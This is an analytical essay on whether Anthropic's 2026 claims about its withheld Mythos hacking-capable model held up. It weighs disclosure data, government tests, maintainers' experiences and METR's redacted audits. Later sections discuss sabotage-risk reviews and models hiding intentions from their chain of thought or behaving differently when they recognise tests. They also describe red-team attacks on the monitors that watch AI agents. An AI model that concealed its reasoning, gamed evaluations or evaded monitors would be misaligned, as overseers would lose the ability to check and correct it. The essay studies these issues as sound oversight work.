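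The security industry had its own reasons to welcome the alarm. Schneier had helped write an emergency briefing for security chiefs. According to Ottenheimer, the briefing repeated the Firefox figure without the 4.4 per cent. One of Ottenheimer's readers quoted its advice that "Mythos is now a boardroom concern, and that creates an opportunity", meaning a chance to ask for money. Swire said, more gently, that security chiefs and vendors have a rational incentive to stress the worst case.

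### Officials and financial regulators

American officials acted on the day of the announcement. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell met the heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs at the Treasury, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan, the only bank among the launch partners, could not attend. Bessent and Powell had called the meeting at short notice, but many of the bankers were already in Washington for another event. White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said Bessent had wanted to make sure the bankers knew about the risks, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026).

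The American government had little reason to do Anthropic a favour. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic was fighting the label in court. The meeting is therefore better evidence of real concern than if a friendly government had called it. It is much weaker evidence that Mythos worked as described, because Bessent and Powell may have been passing on what Anthropic had told the government. Anthropic told Platformer that it had briefed senior officials before the launch and offered to help them evaluate the model, but Newton could not tell whether they had accepted the offer.

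Hassett also told Fox News that Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic had presented the decision as its own. It had tied any wider release of such models to better safeguards and had not mentioned official approval.

Britain's AI Security Institute had early access and found that Mythos succeeded in 73 per cent of expert-level hacking tasks, although the institute's simulated networks had hardly any defences. Martin compared Mythos's success to a footballer scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper. The Bank of England said it had stepped up its testing of AI risks, and it planned to ask banks and insurers how they were preparing.

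Concern spread through the financial system within days. The Bank of Canada met the country's main lenders on 10 April. German banks consulted their authorities the following week, and the head of the International Monetary Fund said on American television that "time is not our friend". A bank that heard three such warnings might have treated them as independent, even if all three were based on Anthropic's announcement.

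Calling a meeting is a small burden compared with the damage from a successful attack on a large bank, so a regulator who thought there was a 1 in 20 chance that Anthropic was right would have called the same meeting as one who was certain. The officials' speed is therefore as consistent with ordinary caution as with Ottenheimer's interpretation that Anthropic's story had captured them.

### What the partners vouched for

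Anthropic said that many partners had already used Mythos for several weeks, so the partners could have given outsiders the missing confirmation. Anthony Grieco, Cisco's chief security officer, said that AI had crossed a threshold and "there is no going back". Igor Tsyganskiy, Microsoft's security chief, called the opportunity to improve security "unprecedented". Ottenheimer noticed that none of the statements he quoted named a bug, a product or a patch. He concluded that the partners had let Anthropic use their names without vouching for any result.

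The partners had reasons to keep their statements vague. A company that finds a security flaw in its own product will not want to publicize it before fixing it. The partners had also signed confidentiality agreements, which Anthropic said they had initially requested. Tech Brew's *Mythos was built behind closed doors. Now everyone’s on notice* reported that Anthropic later loosened the terms so that partners could share findings with other companies, regulators and the public. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, had objected that no contract should stop anyone from warning others about urgent risks.

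The partners' names lend the claims some credibility. Google joined even though it sells competing AI models, much as rival software makers cooperated over the DNS flaw in 2008. But those software makers spent months writing and testing a patch, while a Glasswing partner got free use of an expensive model and only had to supply a quotation.

### Rival explanations for withholding the model

Sceptics proposed several motives other than safety, and each explanation leads to different predictions. *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* (Lee, 2026) reported the suspicion that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve Mythos to everyone, and the company's reply that its motive was purely safety.

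| Why Anthropic withheld Mythos | What outsiders should expect to see |
|---|---|
| Real danger | Access for people who can fix software, whether or not they pay, and a wide release only with safeguards |
| Scarce computing power | High prices, limits on use, and a wide release when new chips arrive |
| Publicity before a share sale | Dramatic examples, few unflattering figures, and timing that suits investors |
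| Advantage for chosen partners | Early access for big customers and investors, and reluctance to let others in |

Anthropic's behaviour fitted fairly well with the explanation that it withheld the model from the public because it was dangerous. It gave access to maintainers of free software, who bring in little money, and planned to try out new safeguards on a less powerful model. But a company with other motives could have taken the same steps without giving up much.

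There are also good reasons to suspect a shortage of computing power. In the June interview *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), Amodei said that Anthropic had planned for its computing needs to grow tenfold a year, or about 1.8 times a quarter. Revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, but he denied having bought too little computing power by any reasonable standard. Mythos also cost five times as much to use as Opus, which suggests it was expensive to run.

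The $100 million of free use does not rule out a shortage, because it was small compared with ordinary demand. At the list price of $25 per million input tokens, it would pay for at most 4 trillion tokens. Platformer reported that Meta employees had used 60 trillion tokens in a recent month, a rate that would use up 4 trillion in about two days. But a shortage does not explain why Anthropic selected customers by the software they looked after, since a company that is only short of chips can raise prices or cap each customer's use.

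The announcement brought publicity. *Release tension* (2026), an article in *The Economist*, described how the board of an Asian lender called in its chief executive to explain how the bank could get into Glasswing. Two months later Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time. That timing is weak evidence of a publicity motive, since AI companies raise money so often that nearly every announcement comes within a few months of a fundraising attempt. In June, Amodei said that withholding Mythos had hurt the company commercially. He would have known, but he would also have had reason to say so if the company had withheld it for publicity.

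Amodei's interviewer named Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia among Anthropic's biggest backers, and all four were launch partners. Ottenheimer called the arrangement a "cartel" and "regulatory capture", meaning that the companies were shaping the rules for their own benefit. He worried that members could fix their own products first and learn which competitors were exposed. One of his readers thought "cartel" implied more coordination than anyone had shown, and preferred to call the arrangement private gatekeeping.

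The list of partners can't show whether danger was Anthropic's only concern. These companies make much of the software and hardware that everyone else depends on, so Anthropic would have chosen most of them even if it had no other motive. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations would join, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to protect the first members' lead for long.

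All four explanations can be true at once. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, combined several, according to the notes in *Anthropic’s New Model, The Mythos Wolf, Glasswing and Alignment* (2026). He thought the security concerns were genuine, but also cited the shortage of computing power, Anthropic's focus on large customers, and its wish to stop Chinese companies from training their own models on Mythos's answers. In *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, written after the later public release, he still accepted the case for the cautious start.

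Suppose a listener thinks there is a one-half chance that Mythos is dangerous and an independent one-half chance that Anthropic is short of chips. The listener also thinks either would be enough to make Anthropic withhold the model. Once Anthropic withholds it, the listener should raise the probability of danger to two thirds. Proof of a chip shortage should bring that back down to one half, but no lower. The shortage would explain the withholding by itself, so the withholding would no longer be evidence for or against danger.

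### GPT-2 as a precedent

Within days, critics were comparing Mythos to GPT-2. Crawford (2026) titled his piece *Anthropic’s Mythos Moment Feels Familiar, and Not in a Good Way*. One of Ottenheimer's readers wrote that GPT-2 had turned out "straight up harmless, and also pretty useless". Marcus later wrote in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that a routine of "Scare, hype, release" had gone on for seven years.

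The comparison with GPT-2 is partly fair. According to *Mythical monster* (2026), also in *The Economist*, Amodei was OpenAI's research director in 2019 and insisted then that the world needed time to prepare. Each company chose who could test its model and gave no date for a general release. Each could also expect only a short delay before others caught up. An open copy of GPT-2 appeared after about six months, and Stamos expected public models to match Mythos at finding bugs in about the same time.

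OpenAI had said how often GPT-2 failed, but Anthropic was less open and did not publish a comparable figure for how often Mythos raised a false alarm before anyone filtered its reports.

But software bugs, unlike fake news, can be patched, and each patch makes the delay more worthwhile. The claims about Mythos are also easier to test, because a programmer can run an attack on OpenBSD and see whether the machine crashes.

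The fact that GPT-2 proved harmless is weak evidence that a far stronger model is harmless too. It is better evidence about the judgement of the people making the claim, but even there it is limited, because OpenAI had been open about being unsure of its decision. The case shows that a developer can worry too early, but it does not show that the developer was lying.

The routine Marcus described also ends with a release, and Anthropic released a public version, Fable 5, in June. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Fable 5 used the same underlying model but passed certain risky requests to a weaker one. Anthropic had written in April that it eventually wanted people to be able to use such models safely at scale, once it had developed safeguards. Both Marcus and Anthropic had therefore led people to expect a release, so it could not show which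 of them was right about the reasons for the delay.

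## What later checks showed about the Mythos claims

By November 2026 outsiders had far more evidence than in April. Anthropic had made part of its list of flaws public, a British government institute had tested Mythos twice, maintainers had read the bug reports, and other companies had tried to find the same bugs with cheaper models.

### How many of the "thousands" were real

Anthropic's April estimate of thousands of serious flaws rested on 198 reviewed reports. Its May update on Project Glasswing reported a harder test. Mythos had rated 6,202 flaws in open-source software as high or critical in severity, and six outside security firms, and occasionally Anthropic's own staff, had examined 1,752 of them. They judged 90.6 per cent to be real, but only 62.4 per cent to be both real and of high or critical severity. If the rest are similar, Mythos had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws, which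 is consistent with the April estimate.

The estimate of more than a thousand further critical flaws looks weaker. Anthropic (2026) reports on its public dashboard that Claude's ratings matched the outside firms' for 88 per cent of 1,868 findings, close to April's 89 per cent. But Claude had rated most of these findings "high", and the firms agreed with 96 per cent of those ratings. Of the 302 findings Claude rated critical, the firms agreed on 170, or 56 per cent. The firms counted 189 critical flaws in total, including those they upgraded, so a forecast based on Claude's ratings would be about 60 per cent too high.

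The 88 per cent figure probably makes Claude look better than it is. It covers only reviewed findings on Anthropic's disclosure ledger, and the company prioritises serious flaws. Many findings that the firms downgraded are probably missing, which would explain why the May figures were so much worse.

### The ledger on 2 November

The dashboard counts findings at each stage between discovery and repair:

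| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from all Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Judged real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after outside review | 1,862 |
| Reported directly by Anthropic | 3,225 |
| Total reported | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The firms judged 94.2 per cent of the findings they reviewed to be real. This only partly answers Schneier and Lie's complaint in Schneier on Security that the rate of false alarms was unknown, because the firms did not see the model's unfiltered output. In April, Carlini and colleagues described using a second copy of Mythos to throw out unconvincing or trivial reports before any person read them.

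Anthropic also uses a generous definition of "real", which includes flaws that somebody had already reported and bugs that maintainers decline to fix because, for example, no attacker could normally reach them. The ledger combines findings from several Claude models, so readers cannot tell from it how many Mythos found.

Anthropic considers the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact, though a slow one. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) reproduced the dashboard's first figures on a security specialists' mailing list. By 22 May, maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596 reported flaws, or 6 per cent. By November the share was 12 per cent. Schneier wrote in June that there was "something fishy about the data", because Mythos was finding so many flaws and almost none had a patch.

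New reports partly explain the low share, since nobody can fix a bug the day it arrives. But every flaw reported by 22 May was at least 164 days old by 2 November. Even if all 629 patches had gone to those 1,596 flaws, they would have covered only about 40 per cent of them. (Anthropic later found duplicates among its reports, so the true ceiling may be slightly higher.)

The missing patches do not show that the bugs are false. Maintainers have replied to 71 per cent of the reports, and Anthropic points out that maintainers are receiving more security reports than before. However, a maintainer can reply to a report without agreeing with it. The company VulnCheck concluded after five months that only 9.8 per cent of the findings had reached a maintainer, because people still have to validate, coordinate and fix them.

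The best evidence is the flaws that are now public. The dashboard lists just under 100 entries from CVE, the standard public catalogue of software flaws. One flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library, let an attacker forge any website's certificate. Another let a stranger become an administrator of the chat program Rocket.Chat. Others are in Linux, OpenSSL and the database PostgreSQL. These are serious bugs in widely used software, so Anthropic clearly had real findings.

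### How to check an entry

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains how a reader can check a finding against its hash commitment. While a flaw is secret, the ledger contains a code and a date, and adds severity ratings once Anthropic has sent the report. After the disclosure period ends, the reader can

1. open the finding's page from the ledger,
2. download the original document, a structured text file that describes the flaw and how to reproduce it,
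3. run the file through the hash function SHA-3-512, which free software can do, and
4. compare the result with the code on the ledger.

If the two match, Anthropic has not changed a character since it computed the code. The ledger held 7,349 codes in November.

The dates are much weaker evidence. Anthropic takes each "date committed" from its own records, and acknowledges that this date can be earlier than the day it computed the code or first listed it. A bug that Claude found in September could therefore carry an April date, and no calculation would reveal this. A reader who saved a copy of the ledger in June can prove that the codes in it existed by then. Anthropic gives each snapshot a checksum, which helps people compare copies, but an outside timestamping service would have proved, at little cost, that each code existed by a given date.

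The document a reader downloads may also be a later version. If Anthropic edits a finding, it creates a new code and marks the old one as withdrawn. The new code proves only what Anthropic had written by the time of the edit.

Anthropic also chose and hired the six firms behind the 94.2 per cent figure. A firm that wants more work has some reason to be lenient, but it also writes the reports sent to maintainers, who would notice if many were wrong.

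Those firms never checked 3,225 of the reports, or 63 per cent of the total. Some maintainers had asked for unchecked findings, and Anthropic warns that the unchecked reports may contain false positives. In April, Anthropic had said contractors were validating every report before it went out, and had promised to announce any change in advance. Its current policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, says only that a report "generally" reflects a finding a human researcher has confirmed.

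In Anthropic's favour, it has made corrections that lowered its own figures. Three of the November totals, including the number of flaws reported, were lower than in October because the company had found duplicates and stopped counting them.

### The fifteen codes from April

The April announcement contained 15 hash commitments, covering attacks on web browsers, several operating systems and a phone's lock screen, among other things. Carlini and colleagues promised to replace each hash with the underlying document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maker. For flaws reported by the day of the announcement, the deadline was 20 August.

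In mid-July all 15 were still closed. Most may not have been due yet, and it is unclear whether Anthropic met the August deadline.

By November the ledger described several flaws that seem to match the hidden ones. In April, Carlini and colleagues had mentioned a bug in an unnamed "memory-safe" program that keeps cloud customers' virtual machines apart. The bug let a customer write into the host's memory. The ledger lists a bug of that kind in Firecracker, which fits the description of the program. It also lists a way for an ordinary FreeBSD user to take control of the machine, like one of the hidden attacks.

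These matches make it more likely that Anthropic had found the flaws it claimed. They cannot be used to check the April commitments, because the ledger uses longer codes computed from differently formatted documents. That check requires the original files. There was little reason left for secrecy in the FreeBSD case, since FreeBSD had published its advisories in April, according to Aisle.

For flaws it reports from January 2027 onward, Anthropic aims to publish the details after 30 days if the severity is high or critical and after 45 days otherwise, down from 90 days.

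### The British government's tests

Britain's AI Security Institute ran its own tests of Mythos rather than relying on Anthropic's examples. Mythos succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level tasks, which tested skills separately. To see whether the model could combine those skills, the institute also built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attacker has to complete 32 steps to take over the network, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours.

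The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos took over the whole network in three of ten attempts. No earlier model had done so. Mythos completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, since three successes are compatible with a true rate of about 7 to 65 per cent.

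Mythos failed on a second network, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment. It got stuck on the network's ordinary office computers, so the failure revealed little about its skill with industrial machinery. In May the institute tested a newer version, which took over the first network in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

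These results support Anthropic's claim that Mythos was a clear step beyond Opus. They only partly support the fears about infrastructure, because the tests did not penalize the model for setting off security alerts, and the institute wrote that it could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended system.

Mythos's lead over other companies' models was also short-lived. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reported the institute's February estimate that AI's hacking abilities were doubling every 4.7 months. By May, both Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were well ahead of that trend.

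### Firefox and curl

The Firefox team had the most encouraging results with Mythos. Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) quoted the team's announcement that Firefox 150 fixed 271 flaws found in a first pass with an early version of the model. A pass with Opus 4.6 shortly before had led to 22 security fixes, about a twelfth as many, but the two passes may also have differed in effort.

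Mozilla, which makes Firefox, said it had seen no bugs that "couldn’t have been found by an elite human researcher", according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. But the number and quality of the findings impressed it. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) says that only months earlier, AI-written reports to open-source projects had mostly been "unwanted slop".

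Digital Citizen's *Claude Mythos Found 271 Vulnerabilities in Firefox* was more skeptical. It reported that Mozilla's official advisory had only 41 CVE entries, three of them credited to Claude, and it described the remaining bugs as minor or not directly exploitable. That conclusion is doubtful because Mozilla often groups many memory bugs under one entry. Mozilla was working with Anthropic, so it was not neutral, but a browser maker gains little by exaggerating the number of vulnerabilities in its own browser.

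Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a data-transfer program with more than 20 billion installations, had a very different experience. Someone with access to Mythos used it to scan curl's 178,000 lines of code and sent him a report of five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. His security team spent several hours on them. As he recounted in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026), three were false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation already describes, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a real flaw of low severity.

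Stenberg concluded that the hype around Mythos had been "primarily marketing". Other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, including probably a dozen or more published vulnerabilities. He acknowledged that those tools were used first, when more easy bugs were left, and that Mythos might do better elsewhere. The report covered about twenty bugs with barely any false positives, and he praised its descriptions of them.

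The two accounts are compatible. Firefox is much larger and more complicated than curl, and curl's developers had already removed most of what an AI could find. Five findings from one project cannot disprove the firms' 94.2 per cent figure, but they show how much such a figure depends on who judges the findings. Stenberg counted three documented weaknesses as false findings, while an outside firm might have counted them as real bugs that the maintainer won't fix.

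### Whether cheaper models could have found the same bugs

Aisle's challenge to Mythos became the main technical dispute. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Aisle's chief scientist, Fort, gave eight inexpensive models the function that contained Mythos's best-known FreeBSD bug, which lets a stranger take over a file server. All eight found the bug, including a model that costs 11 cents per million tokens. But only one fully explained the 27-year-old OpenBSD bug, even though the prompt hinted at the kind of arithmetic involved, and another declared the code secure.

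Two days later Fort added a test that a reader had suggested. He gave six of the models the repaired FreeBSD code, three times each. In 12 of the 18 runs, they reported a flaw that was no longer there.

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested the objection that finding the right code is the hard part. The company, which sells code-scanning tools, gave five models other than Mythos the entire file that contained each bug, eight times per model. For OpenBSD, only one of the 40 attempts put the right function first and explained part of the problem, and none explained all of it. When Semgrep narrowed the task to the faulty function, most models got much closer. The comparison with Mythos is rough, because Mythos could run the code and test its guesses, and its search of OpenBSD took about a thousand runs.

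In *System Over Model*, Fort answered with a simple scanner that feeds every file in turn to a cheap model. In whole-file tests, six models detected the FreeBSD bug in 13 of 18 runs and raised a false alarm about the repaired version in 1 of 18. The scanner then went through about 35,000 files of FreeBSD's core code. Fort's team reviewed the 30 to 40 most promising results and reported several new bugs, and a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed at least one of them. All of this, including a scan of OpenBSD, cost less than $100 in model fees. Fort reported no similar success with the subtle OpenBSD bug that Mythos had found.

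The blogger clearbluejar then tried the scanner with two models that run on a home computer. *System Over Model, Tested* reports that on about 50 FreeBSD files, neither model's final list included the famous bug. Further runs showed that this was mostly bad luck, as one of the models found the bug in all 17 repeat scans of the right file. The lasting problem was false alarms. That model's first list contained 30 "valid" findings, and the blogger read them all and found only one real defect. Adding a step to check whether an attacker could reach the faulty code cut the list to five.

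Aisle was therefore right that cheap models with a good search system can find some of the bugs Anthropic chose to publicize, but Fort's first test had removed most of the work, as critics said. Everyone who tried to find these bugs again also knew there was something to find, whereas Mythos started without that information. Fort sells a competing product, but his new FreeBSD bugs are good evidence because nobody had told the model where they were. On an online forum, where he disclosed his position at Aisle, Fort also said that the company examined curl after Mythos and found six vulnerabilities Mythos had missed.

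Anthropic had never claimed that only Mythos could find serious bugs. In April, Carlini and colleagues wrote that Opus 4.6 found high- and critical-severity flaws "almost everywhere we looked", and urged people without access to Mythos to start with public models. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that they had worried most about Mythos's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks.

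The evidence on attacks is more favourable to Mythos. flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* noted that another company had used Opus 4.6 to attack the FreeBSD bug three days after the patch. But according to Carlini and colleagues, Opus had needed human guidance, whereas Mythos wrote its attack alone. Fort did not test whether his models could build a working attack, but he did ask them how to fit a long attack into a small space. None suggested Mythos's solution of splitting it across several messages. He accepted that Mythos's real lead might be in this kind of invention.

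### The public release

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, Marcus took it as proof that the danger had been overstated. He reasoned that two months had passed since the April announcement without a catastrophe, and that Anthropic had "tacked some guardrails on" and put the model on sale. He also noted that the company's valuation had jumped after the announcement.

The two quiet months are poor evidence, because criminals did not have Mythos then. Anthropic also had not released the version it had warned about. Fable 5 came with safeguards, and at the end of July Cryptography Engineering's *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results* (2026) described Mythos as "(still) unreleased".

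Aisle mentioned an American government directive that suspended access to Mythos for non-US nationals everywhere, after which customers abruptly lost the model. The directive suggests that at least some officials also thought the danger was real, but it isn't evidence of what the model could do.

Marcus could have made a stronger argument from the record of repairs. Anthropic had withheld Mythos so that defenders could fix their software first, but a few weeks before the June release, maintainers had patched only 97 of the open-source flaws it had reported to them, and the repairs were far from finished. If Mythos was as dangerous as Anthropic had said, the release was safe only if the new safeguards worked. Two months without a disaster could not have tested those safeguards, because they had not yet been exposed to public use.

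### Confirmed, narrowed and untested

| Claim | State of the evidence in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mythos found serious, unknown flaws in important software | Confirmed by public CVE records and by Mozilla's fixes |
| It was a clear step beyond Opus 4.6 | Confirmed for long attacks by the AI Security Institute, but not visible in curl |
| It had found thousands of serious flaws | Supported by a large sample, after a cut of nearly 40 per cent |
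| More than a thousand others were critical | Narrowed, because the firms rejected 44 per cent of Claude's "critical" ratings |
| Experts nearly always agreed with its severity ratings | Narrowed to "high" ratings, in a selected sample |
| It could attack every major browser and operating system | Mostly untested in public, with the April documents still closed in mid-July |
| Withholding it prevented serious harm | Untested, because nobody can observe what an April release would have done |

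The largest untested number is from June, when Anthropic announced that its Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own code. The public ledger covers only open-source projects, so outsiders cannot check most of those flaws unless companies such as Apple and Microsoft publish what they found.

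## Independent assessors with access and redacted reports

Outsiders who cannot check a secret claim can still learn from someone who has seen the evidence. A third-party assessor examines a company's private data and writes a report. The company may then redact confidential passages before the public reads it. In 2008, Dan Kaminsky wanted a council of experts to vet secret software flaws in a similar way. AI companies have since tried this approach to assess the risks of their own models, notably with METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California.

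Redactions bring back a smaller version of the original problem, because a reader cannot tell whether a missing passage contained a trade secret or something embarrassing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with terms that partly address this. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material.

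METR did not always have that right. It did its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements, and had no right or responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, it asked people not to call that work auditing.

### The first reviews of Anthropic's reports

In 2025 Anthropic argued that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own against its makers' wishes. It gave METR the full argument and the version it planned to publish, and asked METR to comment publicly on the cuts. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk was low and found the cuts small, clearly marked and justified. It also named the only cuts that affected its assessment.

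METR had to take much of the evidence on trust. It sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, for example that nobody had trained the model to conceal a dangerous ability. It then wanted to check for misrepresentation by interviewing employees who had not seen the company's answers, but had completed only one interview by the time it published. It also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into each new model.

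Anthropic first indicated that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Such pressure can teach a model to keep bad intentions out of its written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

METR's question exposed an error, but only because Anthropic investigated and honestly reported what it found. A dishonest company could have repeated its first answer. METR acknowledged at the time that its methods would not be reliable if a developer tried to game the review.

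In March 2026 METR reviewed a similar report on Opus 4.6 and again agreed that the risk was very low, although it thought several supporting claims were weak. Anthropic's behaviour tests had missed some minor misconduct, and could understate the risk if the model recognised them as tests. METR said it was more confident because the public had already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Assessors would not have that kind of evidence for a model kept secret.

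The next review, in May, was harsher. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion," METR wrote. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the small sample and coarse questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it. METR still accepted the conclusion, but because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

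Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any redactions in that argument. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* noted that the argument relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring and survey data that the public could not see. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave them out. A company can withhold evidence by never putting it in the report, in which case readers see no blacked-out passage to show that something is missing.

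### Four companies in one report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR assessed whether AI agents working inside these companies had the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm deliberately. The companies let it test internal models and read the models' chains of thought.

METR first wrote a private report for each company. According to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies then approved which non-public evidence could appear in the public version, but had no editorial control over it. METR stated that nothing important to the report's conclusions had been removed, except where the report said otherwise. This statement is quite reassuring if readers trust METR to recognise what is important.

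METR has also tested companies' defences itself. In two 2026 exercises listed in METR's *Updates*, its staff spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents, and found new weaknesses at both companies. A successful attack is better evidence than a checklist answer because the assessor does not have to rely on the company's description of its defences.

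### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The assessment METR published on 5 November 2026 went much deeper than its earlier reviews. It concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If each model helps build a better one, models could improve too quickly for people to check whether they are safe.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team was at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and put in the hours of about two and a half full-time employees, or roughly 28 weeks of work for one person. The team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

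Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that Anthropic could turn down particular requests. METR relied on documents and conversations with staff. It did not try out the unreleased models and had not asked to.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate was for well-specified tasks, where a grader can tell whether the answer is right. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

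The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 that covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR suggested that the 1.4 figure may be lower because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals.

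METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If the rate has doubled, other changes alone would have raised it by about a fifth. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, but much less sure about the 80 per cent. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. Another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

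In informal Slack polls, the company's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an hour may still have to wait weeks for the model to train, so the company could be improving its models only twice as fast even if its staff work 12 times faster.

### What Anthropic removed

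METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The version here pairs the kinds of evidence that Bot Mutiny lists as withheld with the nearest public findings.

| Question | What METR could publish | What METR saw but could not describe |
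|---|---|---|
| How much faster are the models improving? | Growth in benchmark scores, and an overall estimate of about double | Key intermediate measures |
| What is causing it? | A guess that AI accounts for about 80 per cent, with remarks from staff | Estimates of progress in algorithms |
| Will it continue? | A general judgement about obstacles | Details of bottlenecks and forecasts |

The redaction in the last row may be the most serious. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, understood from the report that METR had seen no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, and regretted that Anthropic had removed the supporting analysis. Without it, a reader who suspects that a shortage of chips or data will soon slow progress cannot check whether METR properly considered that possibility.

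Anthropic said it wanted to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a plausible safety reason, since a rival that learned which methods were working could copy them and speed up the race. A company would also want to withhold such information for commercial reasons. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, gave both reasons and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

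The explanation is weaker when the reader is not a competitor. In late November Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons business committee in Britain, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. White, who heads the company's British office, refused on 4 December (White, 2026). She wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made those conclusions hard for others to verify.

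Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. Giving a committee a confidential copy would help rival developers only if somebody leaked it. Anthropic's reason therefore supports redacting the public version, but supports refusing the committee only if Anthropic expects a leak.

### A public report that understated the acceleration

METR saw both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, so it could compare them. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

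METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold speed-up. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public sentence was consistent with both 1.97 and 1.3, so a reader could not tell how close Anthropic was to the threshold of 2. A reader as sceptical as Grossman's apple buyers would have taken "not yet 2" to mean very nearly 2.

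The line mattered because Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for dramatic acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

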